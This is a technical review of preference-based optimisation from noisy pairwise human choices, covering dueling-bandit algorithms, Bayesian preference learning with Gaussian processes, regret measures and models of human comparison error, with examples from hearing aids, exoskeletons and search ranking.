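# Learning a person's preferences from noisy choices during optimisation: dueling bandits, Bayesian preference learning and tests of sensitivity to user noise

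## Finding what a person prefers by asking for comparisons

Preference-based optimisation methods search for the option a person likes best when only that person can judge the options. An algorithm shows the person two options, records which one they pick, and uses the answer to decide which two to show next. Engineers have used such methods to tune hearing aids, motorised leg braces and animation software. The main difficulty is that some answers are wrong. People change their minds or forget how the first option felt by the time the second is over, and when two options are nearly equal, the choice may be little better than a guess.

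An audiologist can measure hearing loss, but no instrument measures whether a hearing-aid wearer likes the way a particular restaurant sounds. *The Collaboration between Hearing Aid Users and Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Sound* (Balling, Mølgaard and colleagues, 2021) describes a smartphone feature for finding the sound a wearer prefers, made by the manufacturer Widex, where all four authors work. The feature adjusts amplification in the bass, middle and treble, with 13 steps for each, which gives 2,197 possible settings. The wearer compares at most 24 of the more than 2.4 million possible pairs.

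Comparisons are needed only when performance can't be measured, as with the hearing-aid wearer, who can't give a number for how well a setting works. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews over a hundred hardware studies in which performance can be measured. In these studies, an algorithm tries a setting on a machine, reads off a number such as tracking error, and uses it to pick the next setting.

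Several papers give reasons to ask people for comparisons rather than scores. Yue, Broder and colleagues argue in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (2009) that the taste of food and the quality of search results have no natural scale, but people can easily say whether A tastes better than B. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017), González, Dai and colleagues cite the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky for the finding that people judge differences better than absolute magnitudes. The case for comparisons is probably stronger when the experience is unfamiliar. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues worked with people wearing an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves the legs, and argue in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) that wearers can compare two gaits more easily and reliably than they can score one. Hearing researchers have used paired comparisons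 for nearly half a century, according to *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification*, partly because the method places little demand on auditory memory.

A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, and it doesn't show whether the preferred option was slightly better or much better. Widex recovers some of this missing information by asking hearing-aid wearers how strongly they prefer one sound to the other. Most methods in this field use only the choice itself.

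### The loop, one duel at a time

All of these methods assume that the person has a utility function u, which gives each option x a number u(x) for how much the person likes it. Nobody can observe u directly, and the person could not write it down, so the only evidence of it is the person's choices. If u(A) is larger than u(B), the person tends to pick A. A link function converts the difference in utility into the probability that they pick A.

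The loop starts with a pair of options, and asking a person to compare them is called a duel. In the Widex feature, the first settings are random because there are no earlier answers to guide the choice. The wearer listens to both and answers. Some people will have no preference, and methods handle this differently. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats "no preference" as two opposing votes, one for each option. This leaves the estimated utilities unchanged but still reduces the uncertainty about them.

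A Bayesian method starts with a belief about the utility function (the prior) and revises it after each answer (the posterior). In the simplest case, there are two settings, and the prior gives each an even chance of being the better one. If the person picks the worse setting in 10% of duels, one vote for A raises the probability that A is better to 90%, and a second raises it to nearly 99%. If the error rate is 30%, the first vote raises the probability only to 70%, and A needs five votes in a row to pass 98%. A vote for B cancels one earlier vote for A. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so it gives too much weight to repeated votes from a person who makes the same mistake every time.

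With 2,197 settings, the belief has to cover a whole utility function. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, is the usual way to do this. It gives a best guess of each setting's utility, a margin of uncertainty, and the correlation between the utilities of any two settings. This correlation is strong for settings near each other and almost zero for settings far apart. So when a wearer prefers the sound with more treble, the estimate rises for that setting and its neighbours, including ones the wearer has never heard. Without this sharing of evidence, 24 duels would be far too few. The sharing assumes that a small change in the setting makes only a small change in how much the person likes it.

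The algorithm then has to choose the next pair, which involves the same trade-off as the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and plays one per round. Playing the machine that has paid best so far exploits what the gambler has learned. Trying a less familiar machine explores, and it may reveal a better one or waste a coin. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes the aim as a reasonable compromise between the two. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options per round and sees only which one won, never a payout. For hearing aids, exploiting means offering variations on the current favourite, and exploring means offering a setting from a region the wearer has not yet judged. The algorithm chooses each pair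 using a score called the acquisition function.

The search ends by recommending a setting, usually the one with the highest estimated utility. The Widex feature stops when the wearer is satisfied, when the model predicts little gain from further questions, or at the cap of 24. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025), each participant answered only 12 duels, a number chosen through a pilot study to avoid fatigue and keep people from forgetting the options. Clinics have even less time. *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners* cites a survey of 251 audiologists in which 58% fitted noise reduction at the manufacturer's default and 38% relied on their own expertise. The study describes the time that paired comparisons take as an understandable reason for not using them.

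Liu and colleagues tested the full loop on five able-bodied people walking on a treadmill. Six numbers described the torque that the exoskeleton applied at the hip over one stride, and each search used 20 duels. A session took about 20 minutes, including a few test comparisons at the end, in which participants preferred the tuned setting to a random one 90.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the loop can find a useful setting for real people with few questions, though a random setting is easy to beat. Participants chose the random setting more often when it resembled the tuned one. Some of those choices may have been errors and some may have been correct, but the experiment cannot separate them because nobody knows a participant's true utilities.

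### Counting the cost of a search

A search can recommend a poor option at the end, and it can also show people poor options along the way. Researchers measure these two failures separately but call both measures regret.

Simple regret is the utility of the best option minus the utility of the option finally recommended. Write x* for the best option and x̂ for the recommendation:

simple regret = u(x*) − u(x̂)

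Cumulative regret adds up, over all rounds, how far the shown options fell short of the best one. If round t shows the options x_t and y_t, then

cumulative regret = Σ_t [ (u(x*) − u(x_t)) + (u(x*) − u(y_t)) ]

Suppose the best setting has utility 10. A round that shows settings with utilities 7 and 9 adds 3 + 1 = 4 to the cumulative regret. If the search ends by recommending a setting with utility 9.5, the simple regret is 0.5, regardless of the earlier rounds.

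Simple regret is the natural goal when the questions belong to a short tuning session and the person then lives with the result. A hearing-aid wearer can put up with a few minutes of odd sounds for a setting that lasts for months. Cumulative regret fits when every duel is also real use. A search engine compares two ranking methods on real users' queries, so each poor ranking gives someone worse results. Exoskeletons fall in between, since each bad setting tires the wearer a little. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on cumulative regret and then judge their experiment by the final recommendation.

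Utilities can't be observed, so bandit papers usually express cumulative regret in probabilities. The shortfall of a shown option is the probability that x* would beat it in a duel, minus one half. Some papers add the two shortfalls in each round and others average them, which changes the total by a factor of two. Under this definition, a learner stops accumulating regret if it shows the best option against itself in every round. But it learns nothing from comparing an option with itself, so a learner that commits to the wrong option after a run of misleading answers will keep accumulating regret.

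### Two families of method

Research on these problems grew from two directions. Yue and Joachims (2009) named the first, dueling bandits, in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*. They wanted a search engine to learn from its users' clicks. Clicks are a poor measure of absolute quality because people tend to click on results near the top, but earlier work had shown how to mix the results of two ranking methods and tell from the clicks which method is better. Yue and Joachims considered a continuous space of ranking methods. In the same year, Yue and colleagues studied the version with a fixed list of K options, and most later work on dueling bandits has followed them.

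The typical result in this family is a proof. Yue and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions on how win probabilities relate to one another, expected cumulative regret over T rounds with K options can be kept to at most a constant times (K/ε) · log T. Here ε is the margin by which the best option's chance of beating the runner-up exceeds one half. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Noisier answers reduce ε, which raises the bound. If the best option beats the runner-up in 90% of duels, ε is 0.4. If noise lowers that to 60%, ε is 0.1 and the bound is four times as large.

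The second family began with *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005), in which Chu and Ghahramani placed a Gaussian process prior on a hidden utility function and showed how to update it from pairwise choices that might contain errors. They left the question of which pairs to ask about to future work. *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) addressed that question with an algorithm that chose what to show a person so as to find the most valued item in as few trials as possible. The algorithm saved effort by not modelling the rest of the utility function accurately. Brochu's 2010 thesis, *Interactive Bayesian optimization*, developed the idea for graphics and animation, where a person can recognise smoke or water that looks right but cannot name the parameters that produce it. A tutorial by Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010)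 presented the same extension to a wider readership.

González and colleagues gave the family its current name, preferential Bayesian optimisation, and tried to join the two lines of work. They took the duel as the basic unit from the bandit literature and kept the Gaussian process from the earlier Bayesian methods, but used it to model the outcome of every possible duel. They criticised those earlier methods for choosing new duels greedily, which could make them converge too early on one option, and the bandit methods for ignoring correlations between options.

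That second complaint explains most of the practical difference between the families. A learner that treats 2,197 hearing-aid settings as unrelated needs at least 1,099 duels to show each one once. A search engine with many users can collect that many comparisons and benefit from the guarantee. One person with a phone cannot, so the Gaussian process is worth its extra assumptions there. The families overlap, though. Yue and Joachims started with a continuous space, and Liu and colleagues prove a regret bound for a Gaussian-process method.

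Both families of methods allow for some wrong answers, but a given person's answers may still not be good enough. In an early test of the Widex feature, eight of ten participants reached settings that they significantly preferred to their usual ones in blind comparisons. The search never converged for the other two. Balling and colleagues conclude that these two had no systematic preferences, and so no utility function to maximise. They may be right, but a person with a real but faint preference and a high error rate would probably have produced much the same results after so few questions.

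The budgets leave few spare questions for such a person. Even with perfect answers, it takes at least 12 bare choices to identify one setting among 2,197 if any of them might be the best, and the cap is 24. Smoothness and graded answers ease the problem, and a wearer may be happy with a setting close to the best one. Still, each wrong answer uses up a question and moves the estimate in the wrong direction, which later questions have to correct. How wrong can the answers be before the search stops working?

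## Models of how people err when they compare

How many wrong answers a search can tolerate depends on which comparisons people get wrong. If people err only when two options are almost equally good, each mistake does little harm, but if they err just as often when one option is far better, a single wrong answer can steer the search away from the best region. A noise model gives the probability of each answer for any pair of options. Most optimisers use the probit or logistic model, in which the error rate depends only on the difference in utility. Studies of human choice support this as a first approximation, but also show that some pairs are harder to compare than the difference in utility would suggest.

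### From noisy utilities to a link function

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the idea behind the probit model in 1927. People do not perceive an option's utility exactly. They perceive it with a random error, which differs from one occasion to the next. For options A and B, the perceived utilities are

o(A) = u(A) + e_A and o(B) = u(B) + e_B

where the two errors are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The person picks A when o(A) is larger than o(B), which happens when e_B − e_A is smaller than u(A) − u(B). The variances of independent errors add up, so e_B − e_A is Gaussian with variance 2s² and standard deviation √2·s. This gives

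P(A beats B) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (√2·s) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, use this derivation to simulate users who sometimes contradict themselves. With s = 1, a person answers correctly about 92% of the time when the utilities differ by 2, 76% when they differ by 1, and 56% when they differ by 0.2.

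The logistic model uses a slightly different curve:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)) / λ))

Here λ is the noise level. Bradley and Terry published an equivalent formula in 1952. They gave each option a positive strength and set its chance of winning equal to its share of the two strengths combined. Setting each strength to exp(u/λ) gives the formula above. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) point out in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* that the logistic curve also follows from noisy utilities if the errors have a skewed distribution called the Gumbel instead of a Gaussian one.

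The table compares the two models' error rates at s = 1 and λ = 0.886, values that make their curves equally steep where the options are equally good.

| Difference in utility | Error rate, probit | Error rate, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| 1 | 24.0% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 0.23% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 0.001% | 0.11% |

The choice of curve hardly matters for close pairs. Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, ran no separate experiments with Bradley-Terry noise because it resembles Gaussian noise so closely. But the curves differ on easy pairs. At a difference of 6, the error rate is about one in 90,000 duels under the probit model and about one in 870 under the logistic model. A single error on an easy pair will therefore distort the estimates more if the learner assumes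 the probit model.

Papers also differ in where they add the noise. Wang and colleagues add a single error to the difference in utility rather than one to each option, which removes the √2 from the formula. With a noise level of 1 and a utility difference of 1, their simulated person chooses the better option 84% of the time instead of 76%.

Most simulations draw new errors for every duel, but an option can also have the same error each time it appears. Benavoli and Azzimonti give the example of someone comparing room temperatures in a draughty house. They gave each temperature one fixed error, generated 80 answers, and fitted two models to them. The model that assumed new errors in every duel fitted the noise as if it were real preference, and its estimates were too certain. Asking more questions about the same options would not have helped, because an error that never changes does not average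 out.

### Errors near the best option

Comparisons get harder as a search succeeds, because the options become closer in utility. Early on, a person might compare options with utilities 8 and 6. Later, once the algorithm has found the good region, they might compare options with utilities 9.9 and 9.7. If s stays at 1, the person's error rate rises from 8% to 44%, even though they are no noisier than before.

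Repeating the question helps, but the number of duels needed rises quickly as the options get closer in utility. For a majority vote to pick the better option 95% of the time, it needs 3 duels when the utilities differ by 2, 9 when they differ by 1, and about 210 when they differ by 0.2. For small differences, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of duels.

These late mistakes do little harm in themselves. Someone who wrongly ends up with the option worth 9.7 loses only 0.2 in utility, and few people would answer 210 questions to avoid that. The errors do more harm if the algorithm treats them as reliable evidence about the rest of the utility function. They also make raw error rates misleading, because an algorithm that finds the good region sooner will get more wrong answers than one that keeps showing people easy, mediocre pairs. We can therefore learn little about a person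 from an error rate of 20% unless we know which pairs they compared.

### Why a noise level needs a utility scale

Multiplying every utility and the noise level s by ten leaves the choice probabilities unchanged in both the probit and logistic models. Duels therefore reveal only the ratio of utility differences to the noise level, so no number of answers can distinguish a person with strong preferences and poor judgement from one with mild preferences and good judgement. Modellers have to fix either the scale of the utilities or the noise level by convention. Benavoli and Azzimonti divide all utilities by the noise level, which sets the noise to 1, and then estimate how widely the rescaled utilities vary.

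The value of s alone therefore can't be compared across problems. In one of Benavoli and Azzimonti's temperature examples, a noise level of 0.05 produced 2 wrong answers out of 19. Campigotto and colleagues set the noise variance to 10, a standard deviation of about 3.2, in problems where each satisfied requirement adds between 1 and 100 to the utility. That noise level is more than 60 times the one in the temperature example, but it would reverse a utility difference of 10 only about 1% of the time. Comparing robustness across experiments requires the error rate on a stated set of pairs, or at least the range of the utilities.

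### Constant error rates and lapses

The simplest alternative is a constant error rate, where the person picks the worse option with the same probability however large the difference. The earlier example of a belief about two settings used this model, which did no harm because two settings have only one difference between them. With many options, the model describes someone who always knows which option they prefer but sometimes presses the wrong button.

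Wang and colleagues consider this too simple, because people are likely to confuse nearly equal options but can easily tell a good one from a bad one. Evidence from repeated questions supports their view. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Boerstler and colleagues in which people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. Six pairs came up again in every session. For some of these pairs, 10–18% of answers went against the participant's own majority choice, and answers varied more on the pairs that participants found difficult.

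Still, some errors have little to do with difficulty. A person may look away, misread an option or tap the wrong side of the screen. A lapse model adds a small error rate κ that remains even when the choice is obvious:

P(A beats B) = κ + (1 − 2κ) · Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (√2·s) )

If κ = 2% and s = 1, the error rate at a difference of 6 rises from almost zero to 2%, while at a difference of 0.2 it barely changes. Lapses therefore matter most for pairs where the choice is nearly certain under a plain probit model.

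*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) includes a term of this kind and reports data relevant to it. Participants chose phone plans for an imaginary customer with known data use, so one plan was objectively cheaper. Even when that plan was better or nearly as good on every fee, people gave different answers to the same question about 5% of the time. If a person errs with probability e, independently each time, two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so 5% disagreement implies an error rate of about 2.6%. Inattention is a plausible cause, since people hardly had to weigh one fee against another. But repeating a question can't reveal a mistake that someone makes both times, so the true error rate may be higher.

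### Noise in the answer and noise in the preference

All the models so far keep the utility function fixed and put the error in the answer. But people's preferences may themselves vary from one question to the next. Keswani and colleagues simulate both cases with a utility function that is a weighted sum of d features, w·x. In the first, a random error enters after the person has worked out the two utilities. In the second, which they call preference noise, the person draws new weights around their usual weights w* for every question and then answers without error. If each weight has standard deviation σ/√d, the probability of choosing x over y is

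P(x beats y) = Φ( √d · w*·(x − y) / (σ‖x − y‖) )

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two options. Moving the options closer together shrinks the difference in utility and the noise by the same factor, which leaves the error rate unchanged. With a utility function of this form, preference noise would not make errors more common simply because the options are closer together.

Keswani and colleagues compared a Bayesian method that selects informative questions with one that asks questions at random. The Bayesian method predicted the simulated people's choices better when there was noise in their answers, even at high noise levels, but it lost that advantage with preference noise at almost every noise level above zero.

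It is hard to tell which kind of noise real people have. In the kidney experiment, many participants appeared to weight the patients' features differently from one session to the next. This fits preference noise, but with only 60 questions per session, answer noise would also make the estimated weights vary.

Intransitive choices, such as picking A over B, B over C, and C over A, offer another clue. They can easily happen by chance. If the utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and s = 1, the probit model produces a cycle in about 10% of cases. Researchers therefore have to ask each question many times and look at how often each option wins. Under weak stochastic transitivity, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. Any model with one fixed utility function satisfies this condition if the better option always has more than an even chance of being chosen. Preference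 noise may violate it. For example, someone whose ranking switches evenly between ABC, BCA and CAB will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, treat both weak stochastic transitivity and randomly changing rankings as established ways to model transitive preferences when choices vary.

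Most people's choices fit a transitive model. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, participants made the same ten choices 15 times each for art, brands and gambles. Their answers varied, but most participants, including all those with ventromedial frontal damage, were consistent with a probabilistic form of transitivity. The review *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also reports that violations of transitivity are relatively rare, though mixed motives can produce them. A single utility function with noisy answers is therefore a reasonable starting point for modelling most people.

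### Pairs that are hard to compare

The probit and logistic models also imply a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Data pooled from many people can violate this condition. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time. The condition requires KitKat to beat Fruit Snacks at least 84% of the time, but people chose it only 61% of the time.

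The percentages could arise because people find it harder to compare chocolate with fruit than one chocolate with another, but Si shows that differences in taste are enough to explain them. They fit a population in which 39% of people like Fruit Snacks best, 61% like KitKat best, and nobody makes a mistake. In both datasets Si tested, one on snacks and one on the similarity of images, differences between people explained the violations well without assuming that some comparisons are harder than others. Pooled data of this kind therefore can't show that the probit model is wrong for an individual.

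The phone-plan experiment avoids this problem because all participants had to find the cheapest plan for the same customer. Shubatt and Yang argue that a comparison becomes harder when a person has to weigh larger advantages against larger disadvantages. They measure the ease of a comparison by dividing the options' difference in value by their dissimilarity. Dissimilarity is the sum of the sizes of the differences on each feature, weighted by how much that feature matters.

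Three plans from their paper show how this works. Suppose the customer uses 12 gigabytes a month:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per gigabyte | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | $10.95 | $4.45 | $64.35 |
| X | $11.00 | $3.45 | $52.40 |
| Z | $32.00 | $1.60 | $51.20 |

X saves $11.95 compared with Y, and Z saves $13.15. A probit model would therefore predict slightly fewer errors when people compare Z with Y than when they compare X with Y. But X costs 5 cents more than Y in monthly fees and is much cheaper per gigabyte, so its ratio is 0.99. Choosing Z over Y means paying $21.05 more in fees to save $34.20 on data, which gives a ratio of 0.24.

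People did answer less consistently when the ratio was low. They contradicted themselves about 5% of the time on the easiest phone-plan questions and more than four times as often on the hardest. The pattern was the same after Shubatt and Yang controlled for the difference in value. For choices between lotteries, the rate rose from 16% to nearly 30%. This is strong evidence that errors depend on more than the difference in utility. In their model of two-way choices, though, people still choose the better option more than half the time, so enough answers would reveal the right order.

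Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, propose a model in which options can be both too similar and too different to compare reliably. They represent a person's ideal option as a point, and the person prefers whichever option is closer to it. The person perceives each squared distance with an error proportional to that squared distance. If options p and q lie at squared distances D_p and D_q from the ideal, then

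P(p beats q) = Φ( (D_q − D_p) / (σ₀ · √(D_p² + D_q²)) )

when the errors are Gaussian. Suppose the ideal lies at 1 on a line and σ₀ is 0.5. The person chooses correctly 98% of the time between options at 1 and −1, but only 71% of the time between options at 0.1 and −0.1. They also manage only 71% between 10 and −10, because both options are so far from the ideal that one is only slightly closer in relative terms. With constant noise, the widest pair would be the easiest. Other models make the distance between the options irrelevant, or make answers more reliable as it grows and then less reliable once it is large. Nadagouda and colleagues assume their pattern from the way people seem to make comparisons. The phone-plan results support the idea that dissimilar options can be harder to compare, but they don't test this formula.

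These models predict different error rates near the end of a search. Near a smooth peak, halving two options' distances from the best point cuts the difference in their utility to a quarter. If the noise is constant, the ratio of that difference to the noise also falls to a quarter, and errors become more common. If the noise grows with the options' dissimilarity, the ratio falls only by half and errors rise more slowly. In Nadagouda and colleagues' model, the error rate doesn't change, because both squared distances shrink by the same factor. The standard models may therefore exaggerate how hard the last questions are for real people.

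### Practice, fatigue and order

Users could make fewer errors as they practise during a session, or more as they tire. A modeller can represent either effect by letting the noise level change with the number of duels. Keswani and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people in unfamiliar situations form their preferences as they choose, so their first few answers can be unstable. This may well be true of someone walking in an exoskeleton for the first time.

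If a person's preferences change during questioning, their early answers become misleading as well as noisy. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who switched to an entirely new set of weights partway through. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered and overtook random questioning within 20 questions of the switch. With ten, it did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, because it kept relying on the old answers.

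The evidence for change within a session is weaker. *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* reports that intransitive choices did not change in frequency during the task. Practice and fatigue may both have had negligible effects, or their effects may have cancelled out. The result may not apply to tasks that could be more tiring, such as walking on a treadmill or listening closely to sounds.

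The order of the two options can also affect the choice. The standard models give A the same chance of winning whether the person sees it first or second. But suppose someone favours the second option as if its utility were 1 higher. If A is better than B by 1 and s = 1, they choose correctly 92% of the time when A comes second but only 50% when it comes first. Showing the options in random order prevents the bias from consistently helping one option, but the answers are somewhat noisier, with an average of 71% correct compared with 76% without the bias. If an algorithm always showed the option it currently ranks highest second, it would count the bias as a real preference for that option.

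### Ties and indecision

In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that people prefer one option to another only when the difference in utility exceeds a threshold, the just noticeable difference. Below it they can't tell the options apart. Someone who can't tell A from B, or B from C, may still be able to tell A from C, because two small differences can add up to a noticeable one. If the experimenter requires a choice between options that a person can't tell apart, the person has to guess, and some of those guesses will look like errors.

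Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference from conflict, where a person has strong reasons on both sides. Someone may be unable to choose whether a runaway trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag because they are indifferent, and just as unable to choose between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers because they are conflicted. The Bradley-Terry model represents both cases as a choice close to 50–50. Davidson and, separately, Rao and Kupper extended it around 1970 to allow ties, but a tie alone doesn't show whether the person is indifferent or conflicted.

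Indecision seems to be common in difficult moral choices. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney-allocation decisions. Signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, appeared in 18 of the interviews, and in 8 of those the indecision affected at least two of the three decisions. These signs show that people found the choices hard, not that they chose wrongly. Someone adjusting a hearing aid probably feels less torn.

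In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision could make it possible to learn their preferences with considerably fewer questions. A single "I can't tell" can show that two options are close in utility, whereas with forced choices this becomes clear only after many duels split almost evenly.

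## Dueling-bandit algorithms for a fixed set of options

A learner does not need a noise model when the list of options is short and answers are plentiful. It only needs the probability that each option beats each other option, which it can estimate by counting wins. Dueling-bandit algorithms for a fixed list of K options take this approach. Errors can come from faint preferences, lapses or comparisons that are hard for some other reason, and the source does not matter as long as the duels are independent and the better option wins more than half of them. However, the number of duels needed rises steeply as the win probabilities approach one half.

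### Which option counts as the best

The preference matrix is the table of probabilities p_ij that option i beats option j. Exactly one option wins each duel, so p_ij + p_ji = 1 and p_ii = 1/2. The gap, Δ_ij = p_ij − 1/2, measures how far a pair is from a coin flip. If someone picks the worse of two options 30% of the time, the better option's gap over the worse one is 0.2.

The Condorcet winner is the option that beats every other option more than half the time. The Borda winner is the option with the highest average chance of winning against the others. They can differ:

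| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 95% | 70% |
| C | 45% | 5% | – | 25% |

A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner because it almost always beats C. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, argue for aiming at A, since users would choose it over B in a direct comparison. They add that an ordinary bandit algorithm can find the Borda winner by treating each duel against a random opponent as one pull of a slot machine. The two winners are always the same under the probit and logistic models, where a higher utility improves an option's chances against every opponent.

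If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, there is no Condorcet winner. Researchers then often look for a Copeland winner, an option that beats the largest number of others. At least one always exists, and in this cycle all three options qualify. Zoghi and colleagues measured how often random subsets of 64 methods for ranking search results had a Condorcet winner. The chance was above 97% for every subset size, but a complete ranking without cycles became rare as the subsets grew.

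Early algorithms needed such a ranking and more. The one that Yue and colleagues proposed in 2009 also assumes strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality. If A ranks above B and B above C, the inequality requires A's gap over C to be no larger than the other two gaps added together. Beat the Mean, a later algorithm, weakens the transitivity condition by a factor γ:

γ · Δ_AC ≥ max(Δ_AB, Δ_BC)

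where A is the best option. Setting γ to 1 restores the strong condition. But the algorithm has to know γ in advance, and its regret bound grows with γ⁷. In the search data, γ was 4.85 for a set of 16 methods and 47.3 for all 64. Even the smaller value multiplies the bound by about 63,000.

### The price of a small gap

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple estimate of how many duels it takes to settle one pair. After n duels, the observed share of wins differs from the true probability by Δ or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nΔ²). Setting this to 5% gives

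n = ln(40) / (2Δ²)

| Better option wins | Gap | Duels for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 12 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 47 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 185 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 738 |

For close pairs, these counts are nearly three times what a majority vote needs in practice, because the inequality is a worst-case guarantee and covers errors in both directions. The counts still quadruple when the gap halves.

Finding the better option in every pair soon becomes impractical as the number of options grows. With 64 options there are 2,016 pairs, and if each had a gap of 0.05, settling them all would take about 1.5 million duels. The algorithms below avoid most of these duels by rarely comparing poor options with each other.

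Noise increases the number of duels more than it increases regret. If the best option beats another with probability 1/2 + Δ, ruling out the weaker one takes roughly 1/Δ² duels. Each duel adds only about Δ to the regret, so the total is about 1/Δ, as in Yue and colleagues' bound. If the better option's win rate drops from 70% to 55%, regret grows only about fourfold, but the person has to answer 16 times as many questions.

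### Choosing duels from confidence bounds

Zoghi and colleagues' algorithm, relative upper confidence bound (RUCB), gives each option the benefit of the doubt. If options i and j have met n_ij times by round t, the optimistic estimate of i's chance of beating j is

u_ij = (i's share of wins) + √(α · ln t / n_ij)

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the two options are compared more often. The constant α scales the bonus, and Zoghi and colleagues set it to 0.51 in their experiments.

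In each round, the algorithm first sets aside every option whose optimistic estimate of its chance of beating some rival is below one half, and picks a champion at random from the rest. It then picks as challenger the option with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the champion. The champion itself is a possible challenger, with its chance set to exactly one half. Finally, the person compares the two, and the algorithm updates its counts.

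Suppose a person has answered 60 duels between three options, and A is really the best:

| Pair | Wins | Optimistic estimates in round 61 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 14, B 10 | A 0.88, B 0.71 |
| A and C | A 17, C 3 | A 1.17, C 0.47 |
| B and C | B 11, C 5 | B 1.05, C 0.67 |

Estimates above 1 are impossible as probabilities but don't cause problems here. C's estimate against A is below one half, so C can't be champion. If the algorithm draws B as champion, the strongest challenger is A, at 0.88, and if it draws A, the strongest challenger is B, at 0.71. Either way, it compares A with B, the only pair still in real doubt.

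C may return to contention because the bonus contains ln t, which makes it grow slowly while a pair goes unplayed. Without further duels between A and C, this would happen by about round 122. The growing bonus protects against an early run of wrong answers ruling out a good option. A faces itself only when both rivals' estimates against it are below one half. If A keeps winning 60% of its duels with B, B's estimate takes about 300 duels between them to fall below one half, compared with the 185 duels in the table above. The extra duels are needed because the algorithm checks the result after every round instead of once at the end.

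For the theoretical guarantee, write Δ_i for the gap by which the best option beats option i. With high probability, the number of duels between i and j stays below

4α · ln t / min(Δ_i², Δ_j²)

after an initial period. The bound on expected regret likewise has a squared gap in the denominator. But the initial period depends heavily on α. With three options, 95% confidence and the α of 0.51 used in the experiments, it lasts more than 10¹⁹⁸ rounds, so the guarantee has no practical force at that setting.

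The case for RUCB therefore rests on its performance in simulation. Zoghi and colleagues simulated up to 4.5 million duels between the 64 ranking methods, using a model of how users click. RUCB eventually accumulated a fifth to a tenth of the regret of the best earlier algorithm they tested. This is strong evidence for using RUCB in a busy search engine, but not in a short tuning session.

### Choosing duels by sampling from the posterior

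Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, replace most of this optimism with random draws. For each pair, the algorithm keeps a posterior distribution over the win probability. It starts with every probability equally likely, so after 14 wins for A and 10 for B, the posterior for A's chance of beating B is Beta(15, 11), with a mean of 58%.

The algorithm first excludes options that are unlikely to be Copeland winners, using optimistic estimates like those in RUCB. It then samples a win probability for every pair from its posterior and picks the option that wins the most pairs under these sampled values. To choose an opponent, it samples again and takes the option with the highest sampled probability of beating the first. The first option can again be its own opponent, with a win probability of one half. The algorithm also uses a lower confidence bound to exclude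 opponents that almost certainly beat the first option, since another win would add little information.

With the 60 duels above, C is again excluded as the first pick. B is ahead of A in about 21% of samples, so A is the first pick in roughly four rounds out of five. If the second set of draws also puts A ahead of both rivals, the algorithm compares A with itself. This happens in about 63% of rounds, whereas RUCB at the same point would always compare A with B. These self-comparisons become more frequent as evidence for A accumulates.

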